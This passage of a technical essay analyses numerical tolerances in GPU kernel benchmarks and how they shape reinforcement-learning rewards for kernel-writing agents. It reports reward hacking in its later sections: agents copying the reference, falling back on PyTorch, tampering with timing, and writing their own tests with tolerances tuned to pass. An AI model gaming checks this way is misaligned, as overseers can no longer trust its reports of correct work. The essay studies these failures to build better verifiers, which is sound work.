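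The ratio overstates what low precision alone achieves, because the two benchmarks don't solve the same kind of linear system. HPL-MxP enlarges the diagonal entries of its matrices so that they need no pivoting, which saves communication between processors. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) reports an experiment in which leaving out pivoting on ordinary random matrices made the errors 100 to 100,000 times larger, even in FP64.

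Making the diagonal entries too large makes the problem trivial. Suppose a matrix has a million rows, diagonal entries of a million, and random entries between −1 and 1 everywhere else. Dividing each entry of b by a million already gives a solution accurate to about three digits, and each time that solution is substituted back into the equations, it gains roughly three more. Ten such passes would take about 1/33,000 as many operations as factoring the matrix, and the answer would pass the accuracy test. Dongarra and Luszczek warn against using such matrices for official results. Yet an older version of HPL-MxP's *Rules* prescribed a diagonal that grows in proportion to n, the number of rows.

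Even the benchmark that was meant to score the answer prescribes part of the method, through two further safeguards. Entrants must carry out an LU factorization with the usual operation count, and refinement must converge within 50 iterations. On the harder matrices that Dongarra and Luszczek recommend, the same iterative method took more than 700 iterations without the LU factors.

It prescribes a minimum format too. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, argues in his notes on *HPL-MxP* that factoring in FP8 instead of FP16 roughly doubles the score while solving the same problem to the same accuracy. He writes that FP8 entries began to appear around the SC25 conference in November 2025, and that the organizers then required at least 16 bits. (Dongarra and Luszczek had already stated that minimum in September, so the order of events is unclear.)

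This minimum is hard to defend if only the answer matters, because a machine that reaches the same accuracy in half the time has solved the problem faster. Lockwood objects that the contest rewards low-precision hardware above everything else, using unusually easy equations. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict performance on other equations. Moving from FP16 to FP8 factors lowers the limit on the condition number for simple refinement from about 2,000 to about 16, and few scientific problems have a condition number that low.

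### Emulated FP64

The integer clause in TOP500's rule excludes the version of the Ozaki scheme that builds FP64 matrix products on 8-bit integer units. The clause matters more now that chip makers are putting less hardware into FP64. NVIDIA's specifications for its Rubin GPU list about 33 trillion FP64 operations per second on its ordinary units and 200 trillion for emulated FP64 matrix multiplication. A supercomputer built from these chips is not allowed to use this emulation in its HPL run, even if its owners rely on it every day.

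The strongest argument for admitting emulation is that, unlike refinement, it replaces the FP64 multiplication itself. Any program that multiplies FP64 matrices could use it without changing its algorithm, so the emulated rate may reflect the performance users get more accurately than the native rate does. The main counterargument is that HPL is a poor test of emulation because its matrices contain random numbers of similar size. An emulator that fails on badly scaled data could easily pass HPL.

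The wording also doesn't clearly cover emulation that uses floating-point formats. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) describes a version that multiplies in FP8, which is one such format. The integer clause doesn't mention this kind of method, and the ban on refinement doesn't apply because the method doesn't refine anything. TOP500 could still reject it for not doing the required number of double-precision operations, which would fit the rule's purpose. But that depends on whether an emulated operation counts as a double-precision one, which the rule doesn't specify.

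### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

The industry consortium MLCommons runs the MLPerf benchmarks. The inference tests measure how fast a system runs a trained AI model, and the training tests measure how long a system takes to train one to a set quality. Both sets of tests have two divisions.

In the closed division of the inference tests, every entrant starts from the same trained weights. Entrants may convert them to a smaller format, and MLCommons supplies a small data set for choosing the scale factors. They may mix formats, fuse operations, and replace functions such as the exponential with polynomials. They may also change the matrix-multiplication algorithm, provided the new algorithm's results approach the exact ones as precision increases. This rule applies the FP64 test for approximate algorithms, and it allows Strassen's method. Entrants may not retrain the model, delete nonzero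 weights, or store answers for reuse.

For most models, the system's output must still reach 99% of the score that the reference model gets in FP32 or a 16-bit format, and some tests have a stricter 99.9% category. One task compares the wording of answers from Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, with that of reference answers. The full-precision model scores 44.43, so entrants need 43.99 in the 99% category and 44.39 in the stricter one. Average answer length must also stay within 10% of the full-precision model's, which helps catch converted models whose answers are cut short or run too long.

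This approach allows direct comparison of systems that use different formats. In 2024 NVIDIA reported that its Blackwell GPU ran Llama 2 70B up to four times as fast as its predecessor, the H100, using FP4 where the H100 used FP8. The comparison resembles Bailey's first trick but is much fairer, because NVIDIA disclosed the formats and both systems had to meet an accuracy target. Part of the gain still comes from the format, so a user who needs FP8 wouldn't get the fourfold speedup.

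The drawback is that entrants have no reason to exceed the accuracy target. If a reference model answers 8,000 of 10,000 questions correctly, a converted model passes with 7,920, even if the 80 lost answers all come from one subject.

The open division lets entrants retrain the model, delete weights or use a different model for the same task, as long as they report the accuracy they reach. This allows legitimate techniques that the closed division excludes, such as retraining a model to tolerate FP4 better. But when two entries use different models, it is hard to tell from their speeds which hardware or software is better.

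The closed division of MLPerf's training tests fixes the model and the training method and lets entrants adjust only listed settings, so an entrant can't drop a layer the way a NanoGPT contestant can. Entrants may use low precision if the model reaches the target, and NVIDIA used FP4 for its entries in late 2025. MLCommons also compares how many training examples each entry needed with how many the reference runs needed, because an entry that needs far fewer has probably changed the method.

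### What each kind of rule lets through

| Rule | Legitimate ideas it excludes | Substitutions it admits |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the method (HPL) | Strassen's method, refinement, emulated FP64 | Methods that the wording fails to cover, perhaps including emulation in FP8 |
| Fix the accuracy of the result (MLPerf's inference targets) | Faster methods whose results fall just short | Methods that work only on the test inputs, and losses that an average hides |
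| Separate the contests (HPL and HPL-MxP) | None, if some contest admits each idea | Comparisons between contests that leave out which rules applied |

Rules that restrict which methods are allowed work well for comparing machines, because they keep clever algorithms from obscuring differences in hardware, but they are a poor fit for a test of programming skill, which should also reward better algorithms.

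A rule that specifies only the required accuracy leaves programmers the most freedom. LINPACK once had a contest with such a rule. According to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*, entrants could solve a system of 1,000 equations with any solver that reached the prescribed accuracy. Linear equations are unusually well suited to this rule because substituting a solution back into n equations takes about 2n² operations, far fewer than solving them, and needs no reference solution. Most GPU kernels have no comparable check, so a test has to compare their output with that of another program, which has rounding errors of its own.

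Separate benchmarks work only as long as people say which one a result comes from. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, passed one exaflop on the mixed-precision benchmark in 2020, when it reached little more than 0.4 exaflops on HPL. Frontier was the first machine to pass one exaflop on HPL, in 2022. Both machines can claim an exascale record, so a reader who sees only the word "exascale" can't tell which arithmetic the machine used.

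KernelBench and SOL-ExecBench mostly use the accuracy rule. The history of HPL-MxP suggests that this rule is safe only when shortcuts fail on the test inputs, a condition that KernelBench's all-positive ReLU inputs did not meet. Zhang and colleagues came closer to holding separate contests by reporting BF16 results apart from FP32 ones, but their FP32 contest still mixed TF32 and full-FP32 arithmetic.

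## What does a numerical tolerance accept, and what could replace it?

Testers who compare a kernel's output with a reference have to decide how far apart the two may be. The usual test accepts a kernel if every output value satisfies

|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|.

The relative tolerance, rtol, makes the allowed error grow with the reference value, as rounding errors do. The absolute tolerance, atol, matters near zero, where rtol alone would allow almost no error. With both set to 0.01, a reference value of 1,000 allows an error of 10.01, and a value of 0 allows 0.01. The kernel fails if even one value exceeds its allowed error.

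KernelBench originally set both numbers to 0.01 for every task. Its later code, which Agarwal and colleagues reproduce, uses 0.0001 for FP32 and 0.01 for FP16 and BF16. Published results don't all follow these settings. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, call 0.01 the common setting, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.001 for FP32. Two KernelBench pass rates can therefore come from tests whose tolerances differ by a factor of 100.

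The looser tolerance for 16-bit formats is stricter than it looks. Just above 1,024, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 8 apart, so a tolerance of 0.01 lets the output differ from the reference by at most one step, and a tolerance of 0.0001 would require the two to be identical.

### One matrix product, several formats

KernelBench's first task multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each entry in the result is the sum of 4,096 products that average 0.25, so it is close to 1,024.

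Suppose a kernel rounds its inputs to a smaller format and does everything else in FP32. Rounding a random number between 0 and 1 to the nearest value in the format gives an error with a standard deviation of about 0.22u, where u is the unit roundoff. Both factors in each product are rounded, so the product's error has a standard deviation of about 0.18u. The errors are as often positive as negative, so summing 4,096 products increases the standard deviation only 64-fold (the square root of 4,096), to about 11.4u. Among 16.8 million outputs, the largest error is typically a little over five standard deviations, or about 61u.

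| Format of the inputs | Largest error | Smallest tolerance that accepts it (atol = rtol) |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 or FP16 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| BF16 | 0.24 | 0.00023 |
| FP8 | 3.8 | 0.0037 |

A tolerance of 0.0001 therefore accepts TF32, 0.001 accepts BF16, and 0.01 accepts FP8. On an H200, the peak rate for FP8 is about 30 times the rate for FP32 without tensor cores, so KernelBench's original tolerance meant that kernels could gain a lot of speed by downcasting.

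The five TF32 kernels that Martínez and Sorensen re-ran seem to contradict this estimate, since they failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 and needed between 0.00073 and 0.00092 to pass. The hardware probably cut off the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. Cutting off digits makes positive numbers smaller, so the errors add up instead of cancelling, and each output loses an average of 4u/3 of its value, or 0.67 out of 1,024. Random variation raises the largest error to about 0.72, which requires a tolerance of 0.0007. Shorter sums vary more, which could account for the higher figures. This explanation is an inference, because Martínez and Sorensen describe the conversion as rounding, but it fits their numbers well. If it is right, whether TF32 passes an FP32 test can depend on how the kernel converts its inputs.

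The choice of inputs matters even more. If the matrix entries come from a standard normal distribution, positive and negative products largely cancel. The outputs then have a standard deviation of 64, and many are close to zero. Even with proper rounding, converting the inputs to TF32 causes errors with a standard deviation of 0.019, but the loosest setting allows an error of only 0.01 in an output near zero. By my estimate, about 150,000 of the 16.8 million outputs would fail at 0.01, although the same kernel passes at 0.0001 on uniform inputs. Even a correct FP32 kernel that adds from left to right would probably fail at 0.0001 on a few hundred outputs when the inputs are normally distributed.

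### When zeros pass

The absolute allowance lets much worse errors pass when the correct outputs are small. In KernelBench's softmax task, the 393,216 outputs in each row sum to 1, so the average output is about 0.0000025. A kernel that writes only zeros has a relative error of 100% on every output, but its absolute error is thousands of times smaller than 0.01. For random inputs between 0 and 1, the largest output of a softmax over d values is about 1.58/d, so zeros pass at a tolerance of 0.01 once d exceeds about 160, and at 0.0001 once d exceeds about 16,000.

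Agarwal and colleagues checked 60 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks and found four that accept zeros in BF16:

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass at 0.01 | Zeros pass at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius normalization | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum of each row | 0.0036 | Yes | No |
| L2 normalization | 0.0068 | Yes | No |

One kernel that Agarwal and colleagues generated passed because of the loose tolerance, even though it didn't return zeros. It applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 values instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. It had a speedup of 1.74, and they considered it their best result for two days. Its outputs lie between about 0.0006 and 0.0015, which is hundreds of times too large but well within 0.01 of the correct values. A tolerance of 0.0001 would reject all of them.

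Tightening the tolerance to 0.0001 doesn't fix the softmax task, however. Martínez and Sorensen found that KernelBench still accepts a kernel that skips half the outputs and another that stores every value one position too far to the right. Drawing the scores from a wider range, such as 0 to 10, as they suggest, wouldn't stop zeros from passing, because the largest output would be about 10/393,216, or 0.000025, which is still within the tolerance. The range would have to reach about 40, and using shorter rows would be simpler.

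The mistake is easy to make. Agarwal and colleagues made it at first in their own benchmark, where the largest output of one task was only 1.25 times the tolerance.

### How many faults get through

In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) measured how many faults KernelBench's check misses. They started with correct CUDA kernels for 188 tasks and made thousands of small changes, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a synchronization step. They counted a change only if at least one valid input exposed it, which left 7,384 faults. KernelBench's check, which uses five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, missed 16.9% of them.

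| Kind of fault | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as a wrong operator | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic, such as choosing the wrong one of two equal values | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary, such as skipping the last few elements | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization between threads | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision, such as an FP16 running sum | 271 | 78.6% |

The overall miss rate would be 26% if every change that no input exposed were also a real fault, but some of those changes were probably harmless.

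The last row shows that the check can't enforce a precision plan, but not that four-fifths of these kernels broke the benchmark's rules. KernelBench set the tolerance at 0.01 partly to permit changes of precision. An FP16 running sum is a fault only if the precision plan requires FP32.

### Correct kernels that fail

Fixed tolerances also reject correct kernels. Shi tested kernels from three open-source libraries with the default tolerances of PyTorch's own testing function, which are a relative 0.016 for BF16, 0.001 for FP16 and 0.0000013 for FP32, plus an absolute 0.00001. Under these tolerances, 24% of correct runs from Liger-Kernel and every correct run of two vLLM kernels failed. The kernel was often more accurate than the low-precision PyTorch reference.

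Martínez and Sorensen's textbook kernel failed for a different reason. Each output of that task is a sum of a million products of numbers between 0 and 1, which comes to about 262,000, although they describe the outputs as "of order one". The kernel's error of 53.5 was therefore 0.02%, while the tolerance of 0.0001 allowed an error of about 26. After they switched to Kahan summation, a difference of 0.03 remained, which is the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers at that size.

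No fixed tolerance suits every input to the same kernel. Shi worked out the smallest tolerance that accepts every correct version of a BF16 normalization gradient. It was 0.00625 for normally distributed inputs but 0.125 for rows of nearly zero values, because dividing by a row's tiny magnitude magnifies every rounding error. A tolerance loose enough for both is 20 times too loose for the normally distributed inputs.

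In the histories of 11 kernel libraries, Shi found that developers loosened test tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. Shi checked a sample of the changes by hand. The difference is unsurprising, since a correct kernel that fails a test delays someone's work immediately, while a bug that passes may go unnoticed for months.

One vLLM test allowed absolute and relative errors of up to 0.5 in most configurations and compared only one slice of the output. It missed a wrong memory offset that corrupted results whenever a new text sequence began in the middle of a block. The fix cut the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01.

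### The case for 0.001

Zhang and colleagues argue that KernelBench's tolerance of 0.0001 is too strict for FP32 kernels that add numbers in a different order from PyTorch. They estimate a relative error of 0.00012 for a sum of a million terms, rising to 0.0006 when a task chains several such sums.

The estimate is somewhat high because it uses 0.00000012 for FP32's unit roundoff, twice the correct value. Martínez and Sorensen's verified kernels pass all 100 single-operation tasks at a tolerance of 0.0001, so that setting doesn't rule out every other order of summation. It does rule out some straightforward ones, such as the one in their textbook kernel.

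Tightening the tolerance can also raise the average speedup while reducing the share of tasks solved. At a tolerance of 0.001, GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the single-operation tasks with an average speedup of 0.90. At 0.0001, it solved 83% with an average of 1.25. For the average to rise that much, the kernels that dropped out must have run at only about 0.16 times PyTorch's speed. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Flash gives about 0.04.

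Zhang and colleagues attribute this to tasks with large reductions, such as layer normalization and softmax. KernelBench's softmax task can't be one of them, because an output of all zeros passes it at a tolerance of 0.0001. A more likely explanation is that naive kernels are slow and inaccurate, since they add long sums from left to right. Either way, a speedup averaged over solved tasks can improve just because the test became stricter.

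A tolerance of 0.001 is reasonable if a benchmark is meant to accept any FP32 kernel with the right formula. But it also accepts kernels that use BF16 inputs in the matrix product, so it can't enforce FP32 arithmetic.

### FP64 references and better inputs

A more accurate reference removes one source of false rejections. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* describes a test that computes the reference in FP64, rounds it to the kernel's format, and varies input shapes as well as values, including awkward sizes such as 1, 3 and 1,025. The test caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. One softmax kernel with a bug in its last, partly filled block failed 13 of 30 random cases but none of the ten with regular sizes.

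The author planted the nine bugs, so the result is weak evidence of how often generated kernels are wrong. Parts of the comparison with ordinary benchmarks are also doubtful. One bug omits the factor 0.5 from GELU, which doubles every output. The paper lists that kernel as passing the fixed-shape test, but for an input of 1 the error would be 0.84, far outside any of KernelBench's tolerances.

Du and colleagues looked for the smallest set of inputs that exposes the faults in their study. Two well-chosen inputs per task exposed 98.0% of the faults, while KernelBench's five random inputs exposed 83.1%. When they chose two inputs using only half of the faults, those inputs still exposed 94.8% of the other half. Usually one input was ordinary random data and the other targeted the structure of the task.

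They also measured the two changes in Zhang and colleagues' stricter test separately. The four input distributions caught 4.0 percentage points more faults than the official check, and the tighter tolerance caught another 4.5. Scaling or negating the inputs can't expose a kernel that mishandles other shapes, because the shapes never change. It doesn't help with the softmax task either, because with scores between 0 and 3 the largest output is still only 0.000008, so an output of all zeros passes.

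Extreme inputs can make correct kernels fail. In a sum of 4,096 terms with mixed signs, multiplying the inputs by 300 made a correct FP32 kernel fail at a tolerance of 0.01. Du and colleagues rebuilt the input generator of *The Correctness Illusion* from its description, with values spread over six powers of ten, and correct kernels failed on its inputs 107 times. Their version may be harsher than the original, on which all the correct kernels passed. Still, anyone who designs new inputs should first run several correct kernels on them.

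An FP64 reference requires extra computation and doesn't test parity with a published model, but it can reveal problems in the benchmark itself. Du and colleagues found that for two of KernelBench's whole-model tasks, the official FP32 reference fails the benchmark's tolerance when compared with its FP64 version.

### Tolerances learned from correct runs

A tester can set a tolerance by measuring the errors of correct kernels instead of choosing it by hand. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, runs a correct kernel many times, records the largest error of each run, and multiplies the 95th percentile of those errors by 1.5. For one FP16 attention kernel, this gave a tolerance of 0.000023, 2,184 times tighter than the hand-picked 0.05.

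The new tolerances caught 82.4% of the runs of seven faulty kernels, up from 73.2%. They also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct runs, while the old ones rejected none.

That drawback looks small, but this depends on future inputs resembling past ones. When Shi applied the same rule to other libraries, with PyTorch as the reference, the rule flagged between 31% and 41% of later correct runs. On rows of values close to zero, it flagged at least 90%. SOL-ExecBench calibrates its tolerances from repeated runs of the reference, so they could have the same weakness on inputs outside its tests.

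### Relative size and invariants

Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring the error relative to the whole output. They divide the root-mean-square error by the root-mean-square size of the reference and require the result to be below 0.02 and the largest error to be below 5% of the largest reference value. By the root-mean-square measure, an output of all zeros has a relative error of exactly 1, however small the correct values are, and the softmax over blocks has an error in the hundreds.

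A test can also check invariants, which are properties that every correct output must have. For example, each row of a softmax must add up to 1, and a normalized vector must have length 1. These checks are quick and need no reference output, but they miss some errors. A softmax kernel that wrongly gives every entry in a row the same weight would still pass the row-sum check.

Agarwal and colleagues claim that either of these checks would have caught both of their bad softmax kernels, and that their check on how much of the output a kernel writes would have too. The claim about the output check seems too strong, because the kernel that worked on blocks presumably wrote its whole output.

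Relative error is a poor guide to precision when all the inputs are positive. In the uniform matrix product, BF16 inputs give a relative error of 0.00004 and FP8 inputs 0.0007, because rounding errors cancel while the products add up. Even FP4 inputs, scaled to fill the format's range, would give only about 0.003. Relative error is a much better guide when the products also cancel, as they do with normally distributed inputs. BF16 then gives 0.002 and FP8 about 0.04, so the same limit of 0.02 accepts BF16 and rejects FP8.

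### A separate limit for every output

Shi's tool, numoracle, computes how much error a correct kernel could make on the inputs at hand. The tester writes the reference and its precision plan. The tool evaluates this reference in FP64 and tracks an error bound for every value. Each rounding adds a new error of at most u times the value. Later steps can enlarge or shrink that error. For example, multiplying by 10 makes it ten times larger. When a sum combines independent rounding errors, the tool lets them partly cancel, but it adds them in full if they come from the same rounding.

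In the matrix product, with a plan that requires FP32 throughout, Shi's formula gives a limit of about

8.1 × √4,096 × 2^−24 × Σ|xᵢyᵢ|.

The factor 8.1 keeps the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the output below one in a million, if rounding errors behave randomly. For uniform inputs the limit is about 0.03, and for normal inputs about 0.08. The limit doesn't shrink toward zero when an output is near zero, so correct kernels pass for both kinds of input.

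Errors from BF16 inputs and from truncated TF32 clearly exceed these limits. Rounded TF32 comes right up to the limit on uniformly distributed inputs and might pass, but it should fail on a few hundred outputs when the inputs are normally distributed. Even a computed bound may miss a small loss of precision unless the test inputs are suitable.

The tool also checks the final rounding. Near 257, BF16 numbers are 2 apart, so if the value before rounding is 257.5, a correct kernel must return 258. A kernel that truncates instead of rounding returns 256, an error of 0.6% that passes a tolerance of 0.01. Shi planted 11 faults of this kind in Liger-Kernel. numoracle caught all of them, and the best fixed tolerance caught three.

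Across the three libraries, numoracle caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four kinds of fixed tolerance caught between 59 and 83. On each of two GPUs, numoracle raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels. Shi also tried 400 tuned settings for fixed tolerances on Liger-Kernel. Numoracle caught 50 of the 53 faults there, while the settings that raised false alarms on at most 1% of correct runs caught at most 31.

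Several of the missed faults had effects too small to see on the test inputs. For instance, three kernels misplaced a small safety constant in a normalization, an error that matters only for rows of nearly zero values. numoracle detected all three faults when tested on such rows.

The method takes more work than choosing a tolerance. References for Liger-Kernel took 10 to 29 lines each, and one vLLM kernel needed 145. Checking took a median of 83 times as long as running the kernel, though this was still only 5 to 14 milliseconds. The tool also has to be calibrated for each type of GPU. In 634 cases with extreme inputs, it could not establish that a correct result would stay within range, and returned "inconclusive". Above all, somebody has to write the precision plan, and an error in it can make the test wrong. During development, Shi found a plan that listed a BF16 product as FP32, which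 caused the tool to reject correct kernels.

### Checks without a tolerance

Some properties can be checked without a tolerance. Shah and Shrestha built a verifier with twelve tests, several of which compare results exactly. One puts infinities and "not a number" values (NaNs) into the input and checks that they appear in the same places in the kernel's output as in the reference output. Another runs the kernel five times and requires the outputs to be identical byte for byte.

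They applied it to 2,638 generated kernels from a public training set whose own test had apparently accepted them. Of these, 39.5% failed at least one check that involves no tolerance. Most failures came from the test involving infinities and NaNs. Without it, 8.7% of the kernels failed.

The case for testing NaNs is that they signal that something has gone wrong. If a training run produces a NaN and a kernel turns it into an ordinary number, the run continues with corrupted data and nobody notices. PyTorch's ReLU passes a NaN on, but a kernel that computes ReLU with the GPU's ordinary maximum function returns 0. A drop-in replacement should pass the NaN on too.

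However, many kernels are written for finite inputs, and a specification may say so. For those kernels, 8.7% is the more relevant figure. It also includes some kernels whose results vary from run to run, and a specification may allow that variation.

Exact checks don't measure ordinary rounding error, so the verifier also has tests with computed tolerances. Some of these help detect downcasting. One uses inputs of a million, which become infinity in a kernel that converts them to FP16. Another checks that a kernel with FP16 inputs keeps its running sum in FP32.

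### Proofs

A proof can cover every input, not just the ones a test runs. Martínez and Sorensen had AI agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language in which each kernel comes with a specification and a machine-checked proof. The proof rules out errors such as reading outside an array or letting threads interfere with each other, and it establishes that the kernel computes the specified formula for every permitted size and value. Neither the ReLU shortcut nor a softmax full of zeros could satisfy such a specification.

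The agents produced verified kernels for all 100 single-operation tasks. Most of the kernels are slower than they could be, and the project needed new proof libraries and human review of every kernel. Early on, the agents also tried to avoid the work by submitting wrappers that only called PyTorch and by writing their own test programs with tolerances tuned to pass.

A proof moves the risk of error from the kernel to the specification, which is shorter and easier for a person to read. Most of these proofs do not bound rounding error, so they can replace the search for wrong formulas but not the numerical comparison.

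### Speed limits

Running time can also reveal a wrong kernel. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing it with the hardware's peak rates. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16 takes at least 0.138 ms of arithmetic on an H100, so a faster result means something is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues caught their other bad softmax kernel this way. It had passed the numerical check with a 283× speedup, which is impossible for an operation limited by data movement.

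An impossibly short run time can also be a sign that a kernel used a smaller number format and still passed the tolerance, as in SOL-ExecBench. That is a reason to check the code, but it doesn't prove that precision was lost, since the kernel may have recovered the missing digits with a hi/lo split.

The limit is useless against a slow cheat. The softmax over blocks, at 1.74 times PyTorch's speed, looked entirely plausible.

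### Choosing a combination

The checks fail on different kernels. The next table applies them to the zero-filled softmax, the ReLU kernel that returns its input, and an FP32 matrix product that rounds its inputs to BF16. The inputs are KernelBench's uniform ones except where noted. The results follow from the estimates above.

| Check | Zeros for softmax | ReLU shortcut | BF16 inputs in an FP32 product |
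|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of 0.01 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Tolerance of 0.0001 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Tolerance of 0.001, with scaled and negated inputs | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Relative error below 0.02 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Computed bounds with an FP32 plan | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Proof of the formula | Rejects | Rejects | May accept |

Computed bounds on inputs that include negative numbers would reject all three. Where there is no precision plan, tests that use relative error, varied inputs and a speed limit are practical to run on every kernel, and together they would catch the first two. The BF16 product is harder to judge because a tolerance of 0.0001 rejects it here but can also reject a correct FP32 kernel when the inputs cancel. Without a plan, it isn't clear that the BF16 product should fail.

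## How does a tolerance in the reward decide what an agent learns?

Someone who reads a benchmark result can look at the code and ask whether the task allowed BF16. An agent that learns by reinforcement gets only a number for each kernel it writes, and training makes kernels with high numbers more likely. The usual reward is roughly

R = baseline time / kernel time if error ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

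where the error is the smallest tolerance at which the check would accept the kernel, and t is the tolerance in force.

The reward does not penalize error below t, so the fastest program within the tolerance scores highest, even if it gives up accuracy for only a little speed. Some approximations trade accuracy for speed gradually, as sparse attention does when it keeps fewer tokens, and their highest-scoring setting is right at the limit. Programs tuned that closely can exceed the limit on new inputs, as the perforated video encoder did.

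### Which number format earns the most?

The next table applies this reward to KernelBench's first task, the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of random numbers between 0 and 1. The baseline is FP32 without tensor cores, and the speeds are NVIDIA's peak rates for the H200 relative to that baseline. The thresholds for TF32, BF16 and FP8 are the previous section's estimates. The FP32 threshold is a rough estimate for a kernel that adds from left to right.

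| Format of the inputs | Smallest t that accepts it | Reward at t = 0.00001 | Reward at t = 0.0001 | Reward at t = 0.001 | Reward at t = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.000005 | **1.0** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TF32 | 0.00003 | 0 | **7.4** | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| BF16 | 0.00023 | 0 | 0 | **14.8** | 14.8 |
| FP8 | 0.0037 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **29.5** |

This example is illustrative and wasn't measured. Real kernels run below peak rates, and a TF32 kernel that truncates digits instead of rounding them would need a tolerance of about 0.0007. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. Each time t passes a threshold, a coarser format becomes the best choice, and the reward at least doubles.

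FP16 would do even better than the table suggests. It rounds as finely as TF32 and runs as fast as BF16, so on these inputs it would get a reward of 14.8 at a tolerance of 0.0001. Its weakness is overflow, but inputs between 0 and 1 never cause it. That may be why FP16 appears so often in kernels that downcast, including the Stanford convolution.

A strict tolerance can also lead an agent to learn better methods. At t = 0.00001, an agent that uses the hi/lo split, which takes three FP16 products, could earn up to 4.9. An agent trained at 0.01 has no reason to learn the split, because dropping it always earns more.

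### Earlier programs that searched under an error limit

Researchers used this kind of rule to optimize code long before language models wrote kernels. STOKE, which Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken adapted to floating-point programs in 2014, makes random changes to a short piece of assembly code, such as deleting an instruction or swapping two. It scores each version by combining its running time with a penalty for error. It keeps changes that lower the score, and occasionally one that raises it, so that the search doesn't get stuck. The user sets an allowed error in units in the last place (ULPs), the gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers, and errors within that allowance add no penalty. In FP64, an allowance of about 500 million ULPs leaves roughly the accuracy of FP32.

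STOKE found versions of functions from Intel's hand-written numerical library that ran up to six times as fast. It also made a ray tracer and a physics simulation more than 30% faster overall by optimizing parts that could tolerate less precision. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken could not formally verify most of the results, so they ran a second random search to look for the inputs that produced the largest error, a safeguard missing from a reward that tests five random inputs.

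Precimonious, a tool that Cindy Rubio-González and colleagues presented in 2013, makes a narrower change. It searches for a combination of lower-precision types for a program's variables that runs faster and still meets the user's accuracy limit. It improved speed by up to 41%. The tool reports the type it chose for each variable, so the user can read the choices and reject them.

In both cases, users set the limit for their own program because they wanted to trade accuracy for speed. The tolerance in a training environment usually comes from a benchmark, and its designers may have wanted only to leave room for rounding, but it has the same effect on the optimizer as a limit chosen by users.

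### When the tolerance is too tight

If t is so small that the check rejects correct kernels for adding in a different order, an agent that writes a new kernel risks getting no reward. Calling PyTorch's own function is safer because it normally reproduces the reference's rounding, so it would pass even if t were zero. Suppose that call always earns a reward of 1, while a new kernel passes with probability p and earns its speedup, s, if it does. The new kernel earns a higher reward on average only if p × s > 1. With p = 0.9, a speedup of 1.12 is enough, but with p = 0.5 the kernel has to run more than twice as fast.

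Copying was already a problem for other reasons. *Kevin-32B*, a blog post on the model Kevin (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), describes early experiments in which a 7-billion-parameter model copied the PyTorch reference and wrapped broken kernels in code that fell back on PyTorch when they failed. The project's reward for a correct kernel was 0.3 plus the speedup. Under that formula, a copy would earn about 1.3, because it runs about as fast as the reference.

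Baronio and colleagues observed this behaviour when the tasks were much too hard for the model. The behaviour results from how the training algorithm scales rewards. In the simplest version, the model writes 16 kernels for a task. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each kernel's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 15 kernels get a reward of 0 and a copy gets 1.3, the copy's adjusted reward is √15, or about 3.9, and it would be the same if the copy had got 0.1 or 100.

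A tolerance that rejects most kernels an agent writes itself makes the task harder, so it would probably encourage the agent to copy the PyTorch reference code. Baronio and colleagues prevented copying by giving no reward to code that used PyTorch's functional operators. Even with this rule, a correct kernel can still earn nothing because of its rounding.

### What trained models learned to exploit

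*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used rewards of this kind to train models with 8 to 14 billion parameters to write Triton kernels. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes similar training for AMD hardware.

| Model | Reward for a correct kernel | Inputs in the check | Shortcuts reported |
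|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 0.3 + speedup | Random inputs | Copying the reference, falling back on PyTorch, fusing only cheap steps |
| CUDA-L1 | Based on speedup | 1,000 random inputs | Tampering with the timing |
| TritonRL | Speedup up to 2 for the plan, 1 for the code | 5 random inputs | Dummy kernels with PyTorch doing the main work, seen in earlier trained models |
| Dr. Kernel | 1 + speedup up to 3 + share of GPU time spent in generated kernels | Several random inputs | Kernels that never run, fusing only cheap steps |
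| Stanford's AMD model | Scaled by speedup, up to 3 | Several random seeds | Leaving the expensive operation to PyTorch |

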